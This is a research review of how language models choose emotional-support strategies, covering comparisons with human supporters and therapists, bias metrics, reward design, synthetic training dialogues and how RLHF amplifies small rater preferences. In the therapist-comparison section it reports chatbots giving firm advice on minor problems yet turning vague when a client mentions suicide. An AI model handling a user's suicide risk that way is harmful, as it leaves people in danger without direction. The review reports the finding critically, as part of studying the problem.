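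The models' repertoires are narrow because they repeat the same tactics from one reply to the next. They paraphrase and validate almost every time, and almost never ask questions or disclose anything about themselves. The number of different tactics per reply also varies less, with a standard deviation of about 1.0 for each model in the second study, compared with 1.9 for Reddit comments. GPT-4o's replies were also nearly the same length, averaging 179 words with a standard deviation of 8, while the comments averaged 183 words with a standard deviation of 99.

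Readers may not notice these patterns in a single reply. In *When ELIZA meets therapists*, 13 therapists and ChatGPT responded to written scenarios about couple therapy. The 830 participants could rarely tell which responses came from ChatGPT, although its language differed measurably from the therapists'. A reply that paraphrases, validates and advises can seem well rounded on its own, and readers have to see several to notice how similar they are.

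The evidence for a fixed order is weaker, because it comes mainly from how replies begin.

### Which people make a fair comparison?

The two human samples differ so much that neither can stand for people in general. When the researchers ranked the tactics by how often each group used them, the freelance writers' ranking was almost identical to those of the three models, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but its correlation with the Reddit commenters' ranking was only 0.37.

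The circumstances explain much of the gap. The researchers paid the freelancers and asked for their best empathic response. Reddit commenters chose which posts to answer, and many probably chose posts that reminded them of something in their own lives. Other readers then voted their comments to the top. A model had to answer every post, whether or not it had anything particular to offer. Some freelancers may also have used AI without saying so, which would make the human replies look more like the models'. The researchers removed a few obvious cases but couldn't rule out others.

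The instructions on length also differed. The researchers told the models to write between 100 and 150 words and gave the people no target. This probably doesn't explain the results, although a limit could push out less common tactics. GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit and averaged 234 words, the same as the freelancers. GPT-4o's replies were about as long as the Reddit comments but had a much more uniform mix of tactics.

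A more serious problem is that each model is a single writer, while the human replies came from 27 freelancers and a large number of commenters, and a group will look more varied than any one of its members. One person who answered a thousand posts might also paraphrase in nearly all of them or keep telling the same story. The first study could help test this, since each freelancer answered between 10 and 17 posts, but the published comparison pools them. The pooled comparison still matters for help-seekers, because people who post on a forum will hear from different commenters, whereas everyone who writes to the same chatbot gets replies from the same writer.

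Each of these replies answers a single post. Questions are more useful when the help-seeker can answer them, so both people and models might ask more questions in a live conversation.

### Shorter replies within a conversation

*HEART* tests supporters in the middle of a conversation. Its researchers searched ESConv for moments when a help-seeker reveals distress or conflict, or asks for help, and took at most two from each dialogue. Twelve contributors, including some clinicians, wrote the new human replies. They and the models were limited to a few sentences. A language model then labeled each reply with any number of 15 strategies, and its labels agreed well with those of two human annotators on a sample of 300 (a macro F1 of 0.86).

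People used the 15 strategies more evenly than the models did. The spread in usage rates was 16.3 percentage points for people and about 21 to 23 for the GPT, Llama, Gemini and Claude families. The gap between the most and least common strategies was 60.3 points for people and between 70.7 and 80.3 for the model families. The researchers describe people as combining validation, reframing and encouragement of the help-seeker's own abilities, while the models relied mainly on reassurance, acknowledgement and encouragement. People also changed their approach more than the models did when the help-seeker was hostile.

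These results are consistent with the Reddit studies, but the prompts may have produced some of the difference. The researchers told the models to acknowledge the help-seeker's feelings, while their instructions to the human contributors stressed natural speech, brevity and respect for boundaries. A model that follows its instructions will acknowledge feelings in nearly every reply, which makes its usage rates vary more across strategies.

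The models may also have used more strategies in each reply. GPT's spread and gap are both about 1.3 times the human figures, which is roughly what would happen if it used 30% more strategies per reply in the same proportions.

HEART can't confirm the two largest differences found on Reddit, because its list of strategies has no label for self-disclosure and its label for clarification covers both asking a question and restating what someone said.

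### Is more advice a wider repertoire?

Models sometimes offer more variety than people within a single strategy. In *Empathy on Demand*, Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026) collected 3,652 replies to people who had received abusive comments on social media. The comments ranged from mild insults to a wish that the person would die. The replies came from 604 members of the public, 216 mental health professionals and four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

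GPT-4o then listed every coping method that each reply suggested. The models' replies averaged 5.6 suggestions, compared with 1.3 for the human replies. The models also covered a broader range of methods and recommended different ones than people did. Bergner and colleagues classified the suggestions as approach (such as reporting the abuser or seeking support) or avoidance (such as blocking or ignoring the abuser).

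| Supporter | Approach (%) | Avoidance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 26 | 75 |
| Mental health professionals | 44 | 56 |
| Models | 65 | 35 |

This does not make the repertoire broader, because a repertoire consists of strategies, not individual suggestions. A supporter who tells someone to block the abuser, save the messages, report the account and call a friend has made four suggestions but used one strategy. All four would fall under "providing suggestions" in ESConv, and the coders in the Reddit studies would count four suggestions in a row as a single use of advice. A reply could contain a dozen sensible ideas without using another strategy, such as asking what happened.

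The task also called for advice. The researchers asked members of the public to give supportive advice to a friend, and professionals to answer as if a patient had sought guidance. "Ignore them and block them" is a reasonable answer to a stranger's insult, and a person who writes it may see no need for four more ideas. The figures show that models suggest more ways to cope than people do, but not whether they would use a wider range of strategies if the task left the kind of support open.

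A longer list of suggestions does not always cover more subjects. *One Question, Four Voices* (Ni, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to 85 questions from an online forum for people who care for relatives with Alzheimer's disease or other dementias. The answers came from other carers, physicians, ChatGPT and CareGPT, a version of GPT-4 that can look up past forum discussions. The models' answers clustered around themes of advice, while the carers' answers ranged over emotional struggles, legal and financial worries and daily care, and included stories about their own experience.

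CareGPT could draw on what carers had written, but it didn't respond as they did, and its answers were almost indistinguishable from ChatGPT's on the measures used. The physicians also gave concise answers centred on advice, so this focus isn't unique to models. It may partly reflect what people expect from an expert.

### Comparisons with therapists

Therapists are a more demanding comparison than ESConv's amateur supporters, because they are trained to judge when to ask and when to advise.

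Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, recruited 17 licensed therapists. The researchers wrote two scripts, each with five or six messages from a fictional client. One client was caught between a partner and disapproving parents. The other described depression and social anxiety and later mentioned suicidal thoughts. The therapists replied to each message by text, and so did the May 2024 versions of seven chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion app Replika. Two researchers coded the responses. The table gives the average number of times a therapist or chatbot used each technique across both scripts.

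| Technique | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the client to elaborate | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Making suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Expressing sympathy | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| Affirming something positive | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassuring | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.7 | 2.0 |
| Naming the client's emotions | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The therapists asked for elaboration about twice as often as the chatbots and made fewer than half as many suggestions. These are the two most reliable differences in the table. With only seven chatbots and eight separate tests, the differences in reassurance, affirmation and teaching could be due to chance. The self-disclosure figures are consistent with the zeros in the Reddit study, because the code here covers what a therapist feels during the session, and a chatbot can write that it is worried without inventing a past.

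The chatbots may have made some of the extra suggestions simply because they wrote more, averaging 1,415 words to the therapists' 393. But length can't explain why they asked fewer questions, inviting the client to elaborate only half as often as the therapists did.

The therapists who read transcripts from three of the chatbots thought the chatbots validated and reflected feelings well but gave advice too soon. In the family conflict, for example, the chatbots didn't ask about the client's background or how long the relationship had lasted. One therapist compared this directive style to that of a trainee eager to help.

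The therapists' comments on the second script concern timing. They said they usually avoid telling clients what to do, but become direct when someone is in danger. They would ask whether the client had a plan and the means to carry it out, and would make sure the client reached help. They saw the reverse in the chatbots, which gave firm advice about ordinary problems and became vague when the client mentioned suicide. A count of techniques would not reveal this failure, because a chatbot can use the right number of questions and instructions but use them at the wrong times.

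The scripts limit what the study can show about questions. The client's next message was the same whatever the therapist or chatbot had asked, so a good question never produced a useful answer. Therapists and chatbots might have asked more questions if they had expected real answers.

Teferra, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing*, instead used recordings of this style of counselling, which helps people find their own reasons to change a habit. For each of 3,706 therapist turns in 154 sessions, they gave GPT-4o mini the preceding conversation and had it write the next turn. Its wording had little in common with the therapists', with an average similarity of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is identical. However, an automated rating of how well its replies suited the conversation was 0.72 out of 1.

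Neither score measures strategy, since two people can ask the same question in different words. When the researchers read the pairs that differed most, they found that the therapists often asked a direct follow-up question, clarified a point or brought the session to a close. The model tended to start with an empathic statement and a reflection, even though the prompt listed open-ended questions among the techniques to use. It also wrote much more. Teferra and colleagues don't report how often this happened, and the most dissimilar pairs may exaggerate the difference.

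One system asked about as many open-ended questions as human counsellors did. *Can Conversational AI Counsel for Change?* (2025) describes CounselLLM, a model designed around theories of behaviour change for people who are unsure about improving their diet. Both CounselLLM and the human counsellors in the study used motivational interviewing. Of their turns, 93.8% began with a reflection and 90.1% ended with an open-ended question. The counsellors mostly helped clients imagine themselves without the unhealthy habit, while CounselLLM also explored how clients saw themselves with it.

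This result weakens two simple explanations of narrow repertoires. Language models can evidently ask questions as often as trained counsellors when designed to. The counsellors also followed a fixed order, in about nine turns out of ten, but their order left the client with something to answer, whereas the template in the Reddit replies leads to advice.

### Newer models and the effect of a role

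Most of these comparisons use models from 2023 and 2024. Of these, HEART uses the newest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent model, GPT-5.6 Luna, on 2,991 Reddit posts, but didn't collect human replies for comparison.

Two other language models scored the responses for nine behaviours in three groups. Soothing includes validating feelings, calming the person and affirming their worth. Reframing means offering another interpretation, explaining the reaction in psychological terms or gently disagreeing with the person's moral judgement. Endorsing means agreeing with the person about what caused the problem or who is to blame, or raising the emotional intensity.

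Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80–93% of GPT-5.6 Luna's replies, each reframing behaviour in 68–85% and each endorsing behaviour in 19–40%. The model therefore soothes almost every time, much as the older models validated almost every time. But it also often pushes back gently through reframing, which is close to the "challenging" that Liu and colleagues left out of ESConv.

The mix of strategies also depended on what the person wanted and what role the model was assigned. People who wrote to vent received more soothing and more endorsement than people who asked for advice. Chi and colleagues generated three replies to each post: one with no assigned role, one as a close friend and one as a licensed therapist. Both roles increased soothing. The friend role also increased endorsement and reduced reframing, while the therapist role did the opposite.

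A single sentence about a role can therefore change which strategies a model uses. In the first Reddit study, the people wrote as close friends and the models as peer supporters, so the roles may also explain some of the difference between them. A fairer test would give people and models the same role, include a current model, and count questions and advice, which are not among the nine behaviours that Chi and colleagues measured.

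## Uneven knowledge of strategies and fine-tuning on single answers

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Zhou and colleagues propose that preference bias begins there. In their view, a model learns some strategies better than others, and when it can't identify which one suits a conversation, it uses those it learned better. They accept that uneven examples in later training can add to the bias.

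Research on factual questions has found that models are unreliable about things they half know and often confidently invent answers about things they don't know at all. They also learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning, and tend to invent more answers as they learn them. Zhou and colleagues assume that knowledge of support strategies works the same way.

### Sorting conversations by what the model knows

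Zhou and colleagues tested this idea on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-3.1-8B. They had the model write ten replies to each conversation in the training data, naming a strategy at the start of each reply. Each of the ten prompts contained a different example. They then calculated *c*, the share of the ten replies that named the human supporter's strategy, and sorted the conversations into three groups:

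- **Highly known:** all ten replies named the supporter's strategy (*c* = 1).
- **Weakly known:** some did (*c* between 0 and 1).
- **Unknown:** none did (*c* = 0).

The test cannot establish all that these names imply, because *c* measures agreement with one supporter, and other strategies may suit the moment just as well. Guessing can also look like partial knowledge. A program that chose among eight strategies at random would match the label at least once in ten tries for 74% of conversations, and nearly all of those would count as weakly known.

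### A reward for agreement, consistency and variety

Zhou and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on the full training set, then applied reinforcement learning. The reward starts with *c*, so agreeing with the supporter more often earns more. A further term depends on the entropy *e* of the strategies in the ten replies, divided by its maximum, ln *N*, where *N* is the number of strategies:

- For highly and weakly known conversations, the model earns 1 − *e*/ln *N*, which favours consistency.
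- For unknown conversations, it earns *e*/ln *N*, which favours variety, since trying other strategies may turn up the right one.

A small penalty for drifting away from the starting model completes the reward.

Take the student who failed a chemistry exam. Suppose the human supporter asked a question, while four of the model's ten replies ask a question and six reassure. The conversation is weakly known, and the reward before the penalty is:

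*e* = −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.6 ln 0.6) = 0.67

*e* / ln 8 = 0.67 / 2.08 = 0.32

reward = 0.4 + (1 − 0.32) = 1.08

The reward would rise to 2 if all ten replies asked a question. It would fall only to 1 if all ten reassured and the conversation still counted as weakly known. With one question and nine reassurances, it would be even lower, at 0.94. When a model rarely picks the right strategy, the consistency term can therefore reward it for never picking that strategy. Sorting the conversations again during training would prevent this, because a conversation with ten wrong answers would then count as unknown and earn zero reward.

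The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares a model's replies to the same conversation and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. But *c* and *e* in the published formula describe all ten replies together, so each reply would get the same score apart from the penalty. The program presumably credits individual replies in some way that the formula omits.

### Results

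The table compares the full method with plain prompting, prompting with two examples, ordinary fine-tuning, and GRPO with standard rewards for the correct format and strategy. Higher *Q* and lower *B* are better.

| Model and method | *Q*, ESConv | *B*, ESConv | *Q*, ExTES | *B*, ExTES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, plain prompt | 8.1 | 2.22 | 13.6 | 3.87 |
| Qwen, two examples | 12.4 | 1.19 | 11.8 | 3.83 |
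| Qwen, fine-tuned | 22.1 | 1.79 | 40.5 | 1.06 |
| Qwen, standard rewards | 26.3 | 1.73 | 46.0 | 0.65 |
| Qwen, full method | 26.2 | 1.12 | 47.5 | 0.64 |
| LLaMA, plain prompt | 7.6 | 2.34 | 6.8 | 3.85 |
| LLaMA, two examples | 12.6 | 0.81 | 12.0 | 3.81 |
| LLaMA, fine-tuned | 21.8 | 1.30 | 41.3 | 0.83 |
| LLaMA, standard rewards | 22.7 | 1.27 | 45.8 | 0.75 |
| LLaMA, full method | 24.3 | 1.03 | 48.8 | 0.73 |

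The fairest comparison is with the standard rewards, since both versions had the same fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. On ESConv, the new rewards reduced Qwen's bias from 1.73 to 1.12 without meaningfully changing its proficiency. LLaMA's bias fell less, and on ExTES the new rewards barely changed bias.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Rewarding agreement alone improved every measure for both models, while rewarding entropy alone gave unstable results and made some measures worse. This might be expected, since the entropy term can favour consistent mistakes. Combining the two rewards worked best overall. Adjusting the reward to the three groups of conversations worked better than treating all conversations alike.

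Three annotators compared replies from the full method and the standard-reward version on 50 ESConv dialogues. Across four criteria, including effectiveness and satisfaction, they preferred the full method in 39–41% of comparisons and the standard version in 25–27%, with the rest tied. The annotators agreed fairly well (0.61–0.73, where 1 is perfect), but a lead of this size on 50 dialogues could be due to chance.

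### Does fine-tuning raise bias?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning and standard rewards make models more accurate but also more biased. Their figures only partly support this. Fine-tuning lowered *B* for both models on both datasets compared with plain prompting, and by more than two thirds on ExTES. It raised *B* only on ESConv, and only compared with some of the more elaborate prompts. With two examples in the prompt, *B* was 1.19 for Qwen and 0.81 for LLaMA, while after fine-tuning it was 1.79 and 1.30. Fine-tuned Qwen also had a higher *B* than Qwen prompted to revise its own replies (1.16 and 1.22), but fine-tuned LLaMA had a lower *B* than LLaMA prompted this way.

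Those prompted models are a poor standard because their choices were hardly better than chance. LLaMA with two examples had a lower *B* than the full method, but its *Q* was only 12.6. Picking one of the eight strategies at random would give a *Q* of about 12 on these test sets, with a *B* of about 0.91. The examples may have reduced LLaMA's bias just by making its choices more erratic.

Other results count against a general rule that fine-tuning raises bias. Wan, Labeau and Clavel (2024), in *EmoDynamiX*, tested several models on ESConv's original test set. The *B* of the prompted models, ChatGPT and LLaMA3-70B, ranged from 0.73 to 1.29. Three models fine-tuned to predict the strategy scored between 0.64 and 0.83, and all had higher *Q* values than the prompted ones. The fine-tuned models weren't versions of the prompted ones, so this isn't a direct test of fine-tuning. Adding two examples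 to the prompt lowered ChatGPT's *B* from 0.88 to 0.73 but raised LLaMA3-70B's from 1.03 to 1.29.

### A cause or a correlation?

The experiments show that the rewards can reduce bias on ESConv, but not that gaps in knowledge caused the bias or that those gaps arose during pretraining.

Both models were "Instruct" versions, which developers had already trained to follow instructions and give replies that people like. That training could have introduced a habit of reassurance. *DecoupledESC* (2025) found strong strategy preferences in Qwen and Llama models both before and after fine-tuning for emotional support. The pattern held in four random subsets of the test data, so it is unlikely to be an accident of sampling, but it doesn't show when the preferences arose.

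The sorting is also partly circular. If a model reassured in every reply, every conversation labelled "reassurance" would count as highly known and every other conversation as unknown. The model would appear to understand only that strategy, as Zhou and colleagues' explanation predicts, but a habit of reassuring could produce the same pattern on its own.

Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen and LLaMA on only the weakly known conversations. On ESConv, Qwen's bias *B* was 1.22, compared with 1.79 after training on the full set, and LLaMA's was 1.11, compared with 1.30. Proficiency also fell, from 22.1 to 20.9 for Qwen and from 21.8 to 18.1 for LLaMA, which the researchers attribute to the smaller amount of data. This result is also ambiguous, because they did not train on a random selection of the same size, and the lower bias could come from having fewer examples.

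Selecting these conversations may also have made the strategy labels more balanced. A model biased towards reassurance will tend to get the reassurance cases right every time, so dropping the highly known group removes many examples of that strategy. Counting the labels in each group, and training on a random sample with the same size and label mix as the selected set, would separate these explanations. Researchers could test the role of pretraining by giving the same task to a model before and after instruction training.

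### One label for each reply

Bias can also arise without a gap in knowledge. In ordinary fine-tuning, each conversation comes with one correct answer. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2025) argues that this shows a model which strategy to use but not why others would fit worse. *ESCoT* (2024) points out that public datasets also neglect replies that combine strategies, although its own annotators marked only the main strategy in each reply.

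Suppose human supporters in a certain kind of moment reassure 40% of the time, ask a question 35% and reflect a feeling 25%. Fine-tuning on enough of these moments teaches a model roughly those proportions. If the model then draws its strategies in the same proportions, its mismatches will balance out and *B* will be zero. If it always picks the most likely strategy, it will reassure every time, so all its mismatches will favour reassurance and *B* will reach its maximum.

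Many systems fall between these extremes. A setting called temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low value, 0.4, when they drew their ten replies. At that temperature, the proportions in the example would become about 49% reassurance, 35% questions and 15% reflection, so a slight lead in the training labels can become a larger one in the replies.

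The mix of labels also affects how to interpret *B*. Zhou and colleagues trained on ESConv's own mix but tested on the stage-based sets of Kang and colleagues. "Others" makes up about 18% of ESConv's labels but only 2.6% of those in the test sets. A program that chose labels at random in ESConv's proportions would have a *B* of about 1.3 on these sets, the same as the fine-tuned LLaMA. A real model also responds to the conversation, so the match may be a coincidence, but some of the bias after fine-tuning could come from this difference between training and test data. Wan and colleagues trained and tested on parts of the same dataset, which may be one reason their fine-tuned models scored lower.

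Correcting for uneven labels seems to help only partly. Wan and colleagues weighted errors on rare strategies more heavily during training, and their full system had a *B* of 0.45. But the system also tracked the help-seeker's emotions and linked them to earlier strategies. Without the component that made those links, *B* rose to 0.78, so the weighting alone can't account for the low score.

Adding artificial examples of rare labels has given mixed results in a related task, predicting what a client will do next in counselling. *Transition-Matrix Regularization for Next Dialogue Act Prediction in Counselling Conversations* (2026) describes a training set in which a language model wrote 81% of the examples. The added examples made the labels almost equally common, but accuracy rose slightly for some pretrained models and fell for others. The experiment measured accuracy rather than bias, so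 the added examples may still have made the mix of predictions more even.

### Training dialogues written by other models

Developers increasingly train support models on dialogues that another model wrote. If those dialogues use a narrow mix of strategies, the new model may learn the same mix. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight such collections with ESConv, applying ESConv's eight strategy labels to all of them. It also included PsyDial, which keeps real counsellors' words from online sessions, with some editing, but replaces the clients' words with a model's.

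The table gives the percentage of supporter turns with each of four labels for ESConv, PsyDial and six of the model-written collections. The last column gives strategy entropy (maximum 3 bits), calculated from the shares of all eight labels.

| Collection | Author of the supporter's turns | Question | Affirmation | Suggestions | Self-disclosure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Crowdworkers | 23.8 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 11.9 | 2.67 |
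| PsyDial | Counsellors | 25.0 | 27.5 | 8.6 | 1.2 | 2.60 |
| CACTUS | GPT-4o | 26.2 | 25.2 | 32.5 | 0.0 | 2.18 |
| Zero-shot | One model per dialogue | 14.1 | 50.1 | 17.9 | 1.8 | 2.18 |
| SimPsyDial | GPT-4 | 17.6 | 17.1 | 49.0 | 0.1 | 2.08 |
| PsyChain | Several model agents | 7.4 | 23.8 | 47.4 | 0.1 | 2.04 |
| Dual Agent | One of two models in conversation | 4.7 | 47.5 | 38.2 | 0.0 | 1.73 |
| PsychEval | GPT-5 | 47.4 | 2.0 | 46.6 | 0.1 | 1.40 |

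In all eight model-written collections, the two most common strategies account for 59–94% of turns, compared with 44% in ESConv. The lack of self-disclosure doesn't explain this difference, because PsyDial's counsellors also rarely disclosed anything about themselves, but their strategy entropy was close to that of ESConv's supporters.

However, the favoured strategies differ between datasets and often follow the instructions in the prompts. The prompt for PsychEval called for frequent questioning, and questions make up almost half of its supporter turns. Gong and colleagues told the models that generated the Zero-shot and Dual Agent collections to validate the person's feelings, and affirmation is the dominant strategy in both. A model trained on such data could learn to ask too many questions as easily as too few.

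Asking models to vary their support strategies barely increased variety. Gong and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 dialogues with their usual prompt and 100 with an added instruction to vary the strategies and not to validate by default. The entropy of the strategies, as a share of its maximum, rose from 0.62 to 0.64, far below ESConv's 0.89. Newer models also changed little. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 0.65 to 0.71 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 0.70 to 0.73, while GPT-6.1 Sol fell from 0.73 to 0.72. The new instruction came directly after an existing one to validate the person's feelings, so the models received conflicting requests.

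Human examples may work better than instructions. For *SocialSim*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 example dialogues from ESConv and detailed profiles of help-seekers, and had it reason about the person's situation before each reply. The resulting dataset, SSConv, has 3,229 dialogues that follow ESConv's shift from questions to comfort and suggestions. They contain little self-disclosure but more questions, suggestions and information than ESConv. For *CounselTraj*, Qi and Inaba (2026) instead trained a planner on sequences of moves from role-play between human counsellors, then had a model expand short artificial dialogues to follow the planned sequences. Judge models rated these dialogues higher than ones the same model expanded without a plan, but the ratings measure quality rather than the range of strategies.

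### Do models inherit the narrow mix?

*When Less Is More* (Qi, 2026) is the closest test of inheritance. Qi studied minimal responses, such as "I see" or "that sounds difficult", which let a person keep talking and have no separate label in ESConv. They made up 4–21% of counsellor turns in three collections based on human counselling, but Qi found only 74 among more than 900,000 turns in four model-written collections.

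Qi then gave several models 284 moments from PsyDial at which the counsellor had used a minimal response. SoulChat2.0 and MindChat, two counselling models trained on artificial dialogues, gave a minimal response in 0% and 0.35% of cases respectively. A model trained on PsyDial, excluding the test conversations, did so in 12.68%.

This is what inheritance would look like, but the models differed in more than their training dialogues, and the test moments came from the same collection as the successful model's training data. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-8B, which had no special counselling training, also gave no minimal responses under an ordinary prompt. The artificial dialogues may therefore have failed to correct an existing habit rather than created one.

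The ExTES results of Zhou and colleagues show why *B* could miss inherited narrowness. After fine-tuning, both models had a *Q* of about 41 on ExTES but only 22 on ESConv, even though ExTES has twice as many strategies. ChatGPT's choices in ExTES are evidently easier to predict than those of ESConv's many human supporters. The fine-tuned models also had a low *B* on ExTES, but this means only that their mix of strategies was close to ChatGPT's. A model that copied a narrow dataset perfectly would have a *B* of zero.

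A better test would train the same model on human and artificial dialogues and count the strategies in its replies. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama-2-7B on the human dialogues in ESConv and on three artificial datasets, including ExTES and SSConv, but they measured variety in wording, not strategy. On ESConv's test set, 25.4% of the two-word sequences in replies from the ESConv version were distinct, compared with 22.0% for the ExTES version and 25.1% for the SSConv version. Less varied wording could accompany a narrower mix of strategies, but it could also come from longer replies. People who chatted with these models preferred the SSConv version to the ESConv version in 65 of 72 comparisons, so developers have a reason to use artificial dialogues whatever their effect on the range of strategies.

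## Raters and judge models that reward warm, familiar replies

After supervised fine-tuning, many developers train a model further on people's preferences, using *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Raters compare replies to the same message and choose the better one. A second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict their choices and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, explains its effect mainly as a change in style. In emotional support, a warmer style may also change which strategies a model uses, because reassurance usually sounds warmer than a question.

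### How a small lead becomes a habit

A model that pursued reward alone could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving away from the original model, and a setting called *β* controls its size. Training looks for the probabilities that maximise:

average reward − *β* × average of ln(new probability / original probability)

At the best balance, moving a little probability from one reply to another gains nothing. If *r* is a reply's reward, then *r* − *β* ln(new / original) must be the same for every reply. Rearranging this gives a standard result, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, use to explain why trained models repeat themselves:

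new probability ∝ original probability × exp(*r* / *β*)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference optimisation, is designed to reach the same result without a reward model.

Suppose a model is answering the student who failed a chemistry exam, and it is twice as likely to reassure as to ask a question. The reward for reassurance is 0.5 higher, and *β* is 0.25. Training changes the ratio of 2 to:

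2 × exp(0.5 / 0.25) = 2 × 7.39 = 14.8

The model is now about 15 times as likely to reassure as to choose the other option. If these were its only two options, reassurance would rise from 67% to 94% of its replies.

A mild preference among raters is enough to produce this change. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, the ranking method that Kang and colleagues adapted to calculate preference bias. Under that model, a reward gap of 0.5 means raters pick the reassuring reply 62% of the time, or odds of 1.65 to 1. Training raises those odds to the power 1/*β*, which here is the fourth power, and 1.65⁴ is about 7.4.

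The table shows how the same 62% majority would affect the model at other values of *β*.

| *β* | Ratio of reassurance to questions | Share of reassurance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2 | 67 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 77 |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 84 |
| 0.25 | 14.8 | 94 |
| 0.1 | 297 | 99.7 |

These are the points that training heads towards, and it may stop before it reaches them.

The formula applies to each conversation separately, so it doesn't always narrow a repertoire. If raters preferred questions early in a conversation and reassurance later, the trained model would nearly always follow that pattern. It would be more predictable at each point but would still use both strategies often. The repertoire narrows when raters prefer the same strategies in most situations.

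A strategy that the model rarely uses also starts at a disadvantage. If a model reassures in 50% of its replies and asks a question in 1%, raters would have to prefer the question about 73% of the time for the two to become equally common at a *β* of 0.25. Raters may never get to express that preference, because they often compare replies that the model itself wrote, and few of those will ask a question.

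### What raters like

People consistently prefer models' supportive replies to human ones when they don't know who wrote them. For *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, 500 people rated the empathy of replies from the first of its two Reddit studies on a scale from 1 to 5. The freelance writers' replies averaged 3.71, and the three models' averaged between 4.14 and 4.20. The models' replies also scored higher for appropriateness.

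Length doesn't explain the gap. GPT-4 Turbo's replies were as long as the freelancers' on average, and Qwen2.5's were much shorter but had the highest rating.

Two reviews that the researchers cite found the same preference elsewhere. In one, all 19 effect sizes favoured AI, with an average advantage of 0.54 standard deviations, and in the other, 13 of 15 studies favoured AI. Other experiments show that people rate a reply as less empathic when they learn that an AI wrote it, so blind ratings overstate how empathic the same text would seem to a user who knows its source.

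The lead was smaller in *HEART*, where raters chose between short replies to the same moment in a conversation. They preferred the model's reply in 46.8% of comparisons and the human's in 35.8%, with 17.4% ties. Five people judged each pair, without a scoring guide. The average includes weak models as well as strong ones, so it understates how much raters favour the best models.

The psychologist Desmond Ong worked on HEART, the Reddit studies and the review with the 19 effect sizes, so these sources are not fully independent. But the second review found much the same, and the overall preference is well established.

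What raters like about the replies is less clear. The Reddit researchers suggest that models have learned a template that people like, but they don't report whether replies that fit the template scored higher than others. They could check this with their data, since many of the freelancers' replies also fit the template. If those replies were rated higher than the freelancers' other replies, the choice or order of tactics would be a plausible reason.

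Better wording could also explain the ratings. The freelancers ranked the ten tactics almost exactly as the models did, yet they scored nearly half a point lower. HEART cites the models' politeness, fluency and even tone, whereas some human replies are blunt or hesitant. Kang and colleagues' experiment with random strategies also suggests that the choice of strategy affects ratings only slightly.

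Raters' liking for models' replies therefore isn't evidence that raters prefer reassurance to questions. Testing that would require pairs of replies by the same writer, equal in length and polish, in which one reassures and the other asks a question. Without such a test, the reward gap of 0.5 in the example remains an assumption.

### Where judge models differ from people

Developers also use judge models in place of raters to create training data. For example, GPT-4 labeled UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Any preference that judge models share can therefore enter training directly.

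HEART compared the choices of GPT, Claude and Gemini judges with those of people on 1,125 pairs of replies. The judges agreed with people 78.7% of the time, almost as often as people agreed with each other (79.5%). Agreement fell to 61.3% on ambiguous pairs, where the five raters had no clear consensus and the judges' scores were also mixed.

Some of that fall was inevitable, because when people are split, one more rater could change the majority view, and no judge could match it reliably. When the judges differed from people, they were more likely to favour warm replies that ignored the details of the conversation, such as "I'm really sorry you're feeling this way. That sounds really tough." HEART doesn't report how much more likely this was.

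The judge models did this even though they, unlike the human raters, had a scoring guide that warned against it. The guide called for replies that track specific details "rather than offering generic reassurance", and it gave a relevant follow-up question as one example of moving a conversation forward. Written instructions may not be enough to remove a judge model's preference for general warmth.

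Adding judges from other companies may not remove the bias either. Any two of the three judges agreed with each other in 85–87% of comparisons, more often than they agreed with people. A panel of such judges could look reliable because its members agree, even if they all share the same bias.

HEART's researchers include staff of Hippocratic AI, whose model, Polaris 4.0, came second of the 18 entries with a rating of 1604, just behind GPT-5. The researchers also wrote the guide that the judges used. This is a reason for caution about the ranking of individual models, but it matters less for how often judges agree with people.

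A judge model can also give different scores to different strategies. In *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026), a judge model scored real therapists' turns from 0 to 3 on how well they met the client's position and respected the client's freedom to choose. Reflections averaged 1.78, open questions 1.59 and information 1.30. This order agrees with the standards of motivational interviewing, the counselling style in the recordings, and the turns came at different moments, so the differences aren't evidence that the judge was wrong. But if a developer used this score alone as a reward, reflections would have a small advantage over questions, and training could turn it into a large one.

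### A liking for typical text

Raters may also prefer replies just because they are familiar. Zhang and colleagues call this *typicality bias*. They draw on psychology research that found that people like things they have encountered before, and that text seems truer and better when it is easy to read. They measure a reply's typicality by the probability that a *base model*, which has only been pretrained, assigns to it.

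They then split the reward into the reply's real value and a bonus for typicality, whose size they call α:

*r* = real value + α × ln(original probability)

Putting this into the earlier formula gives:

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 + α/*β*) × exp(real value / *β*)

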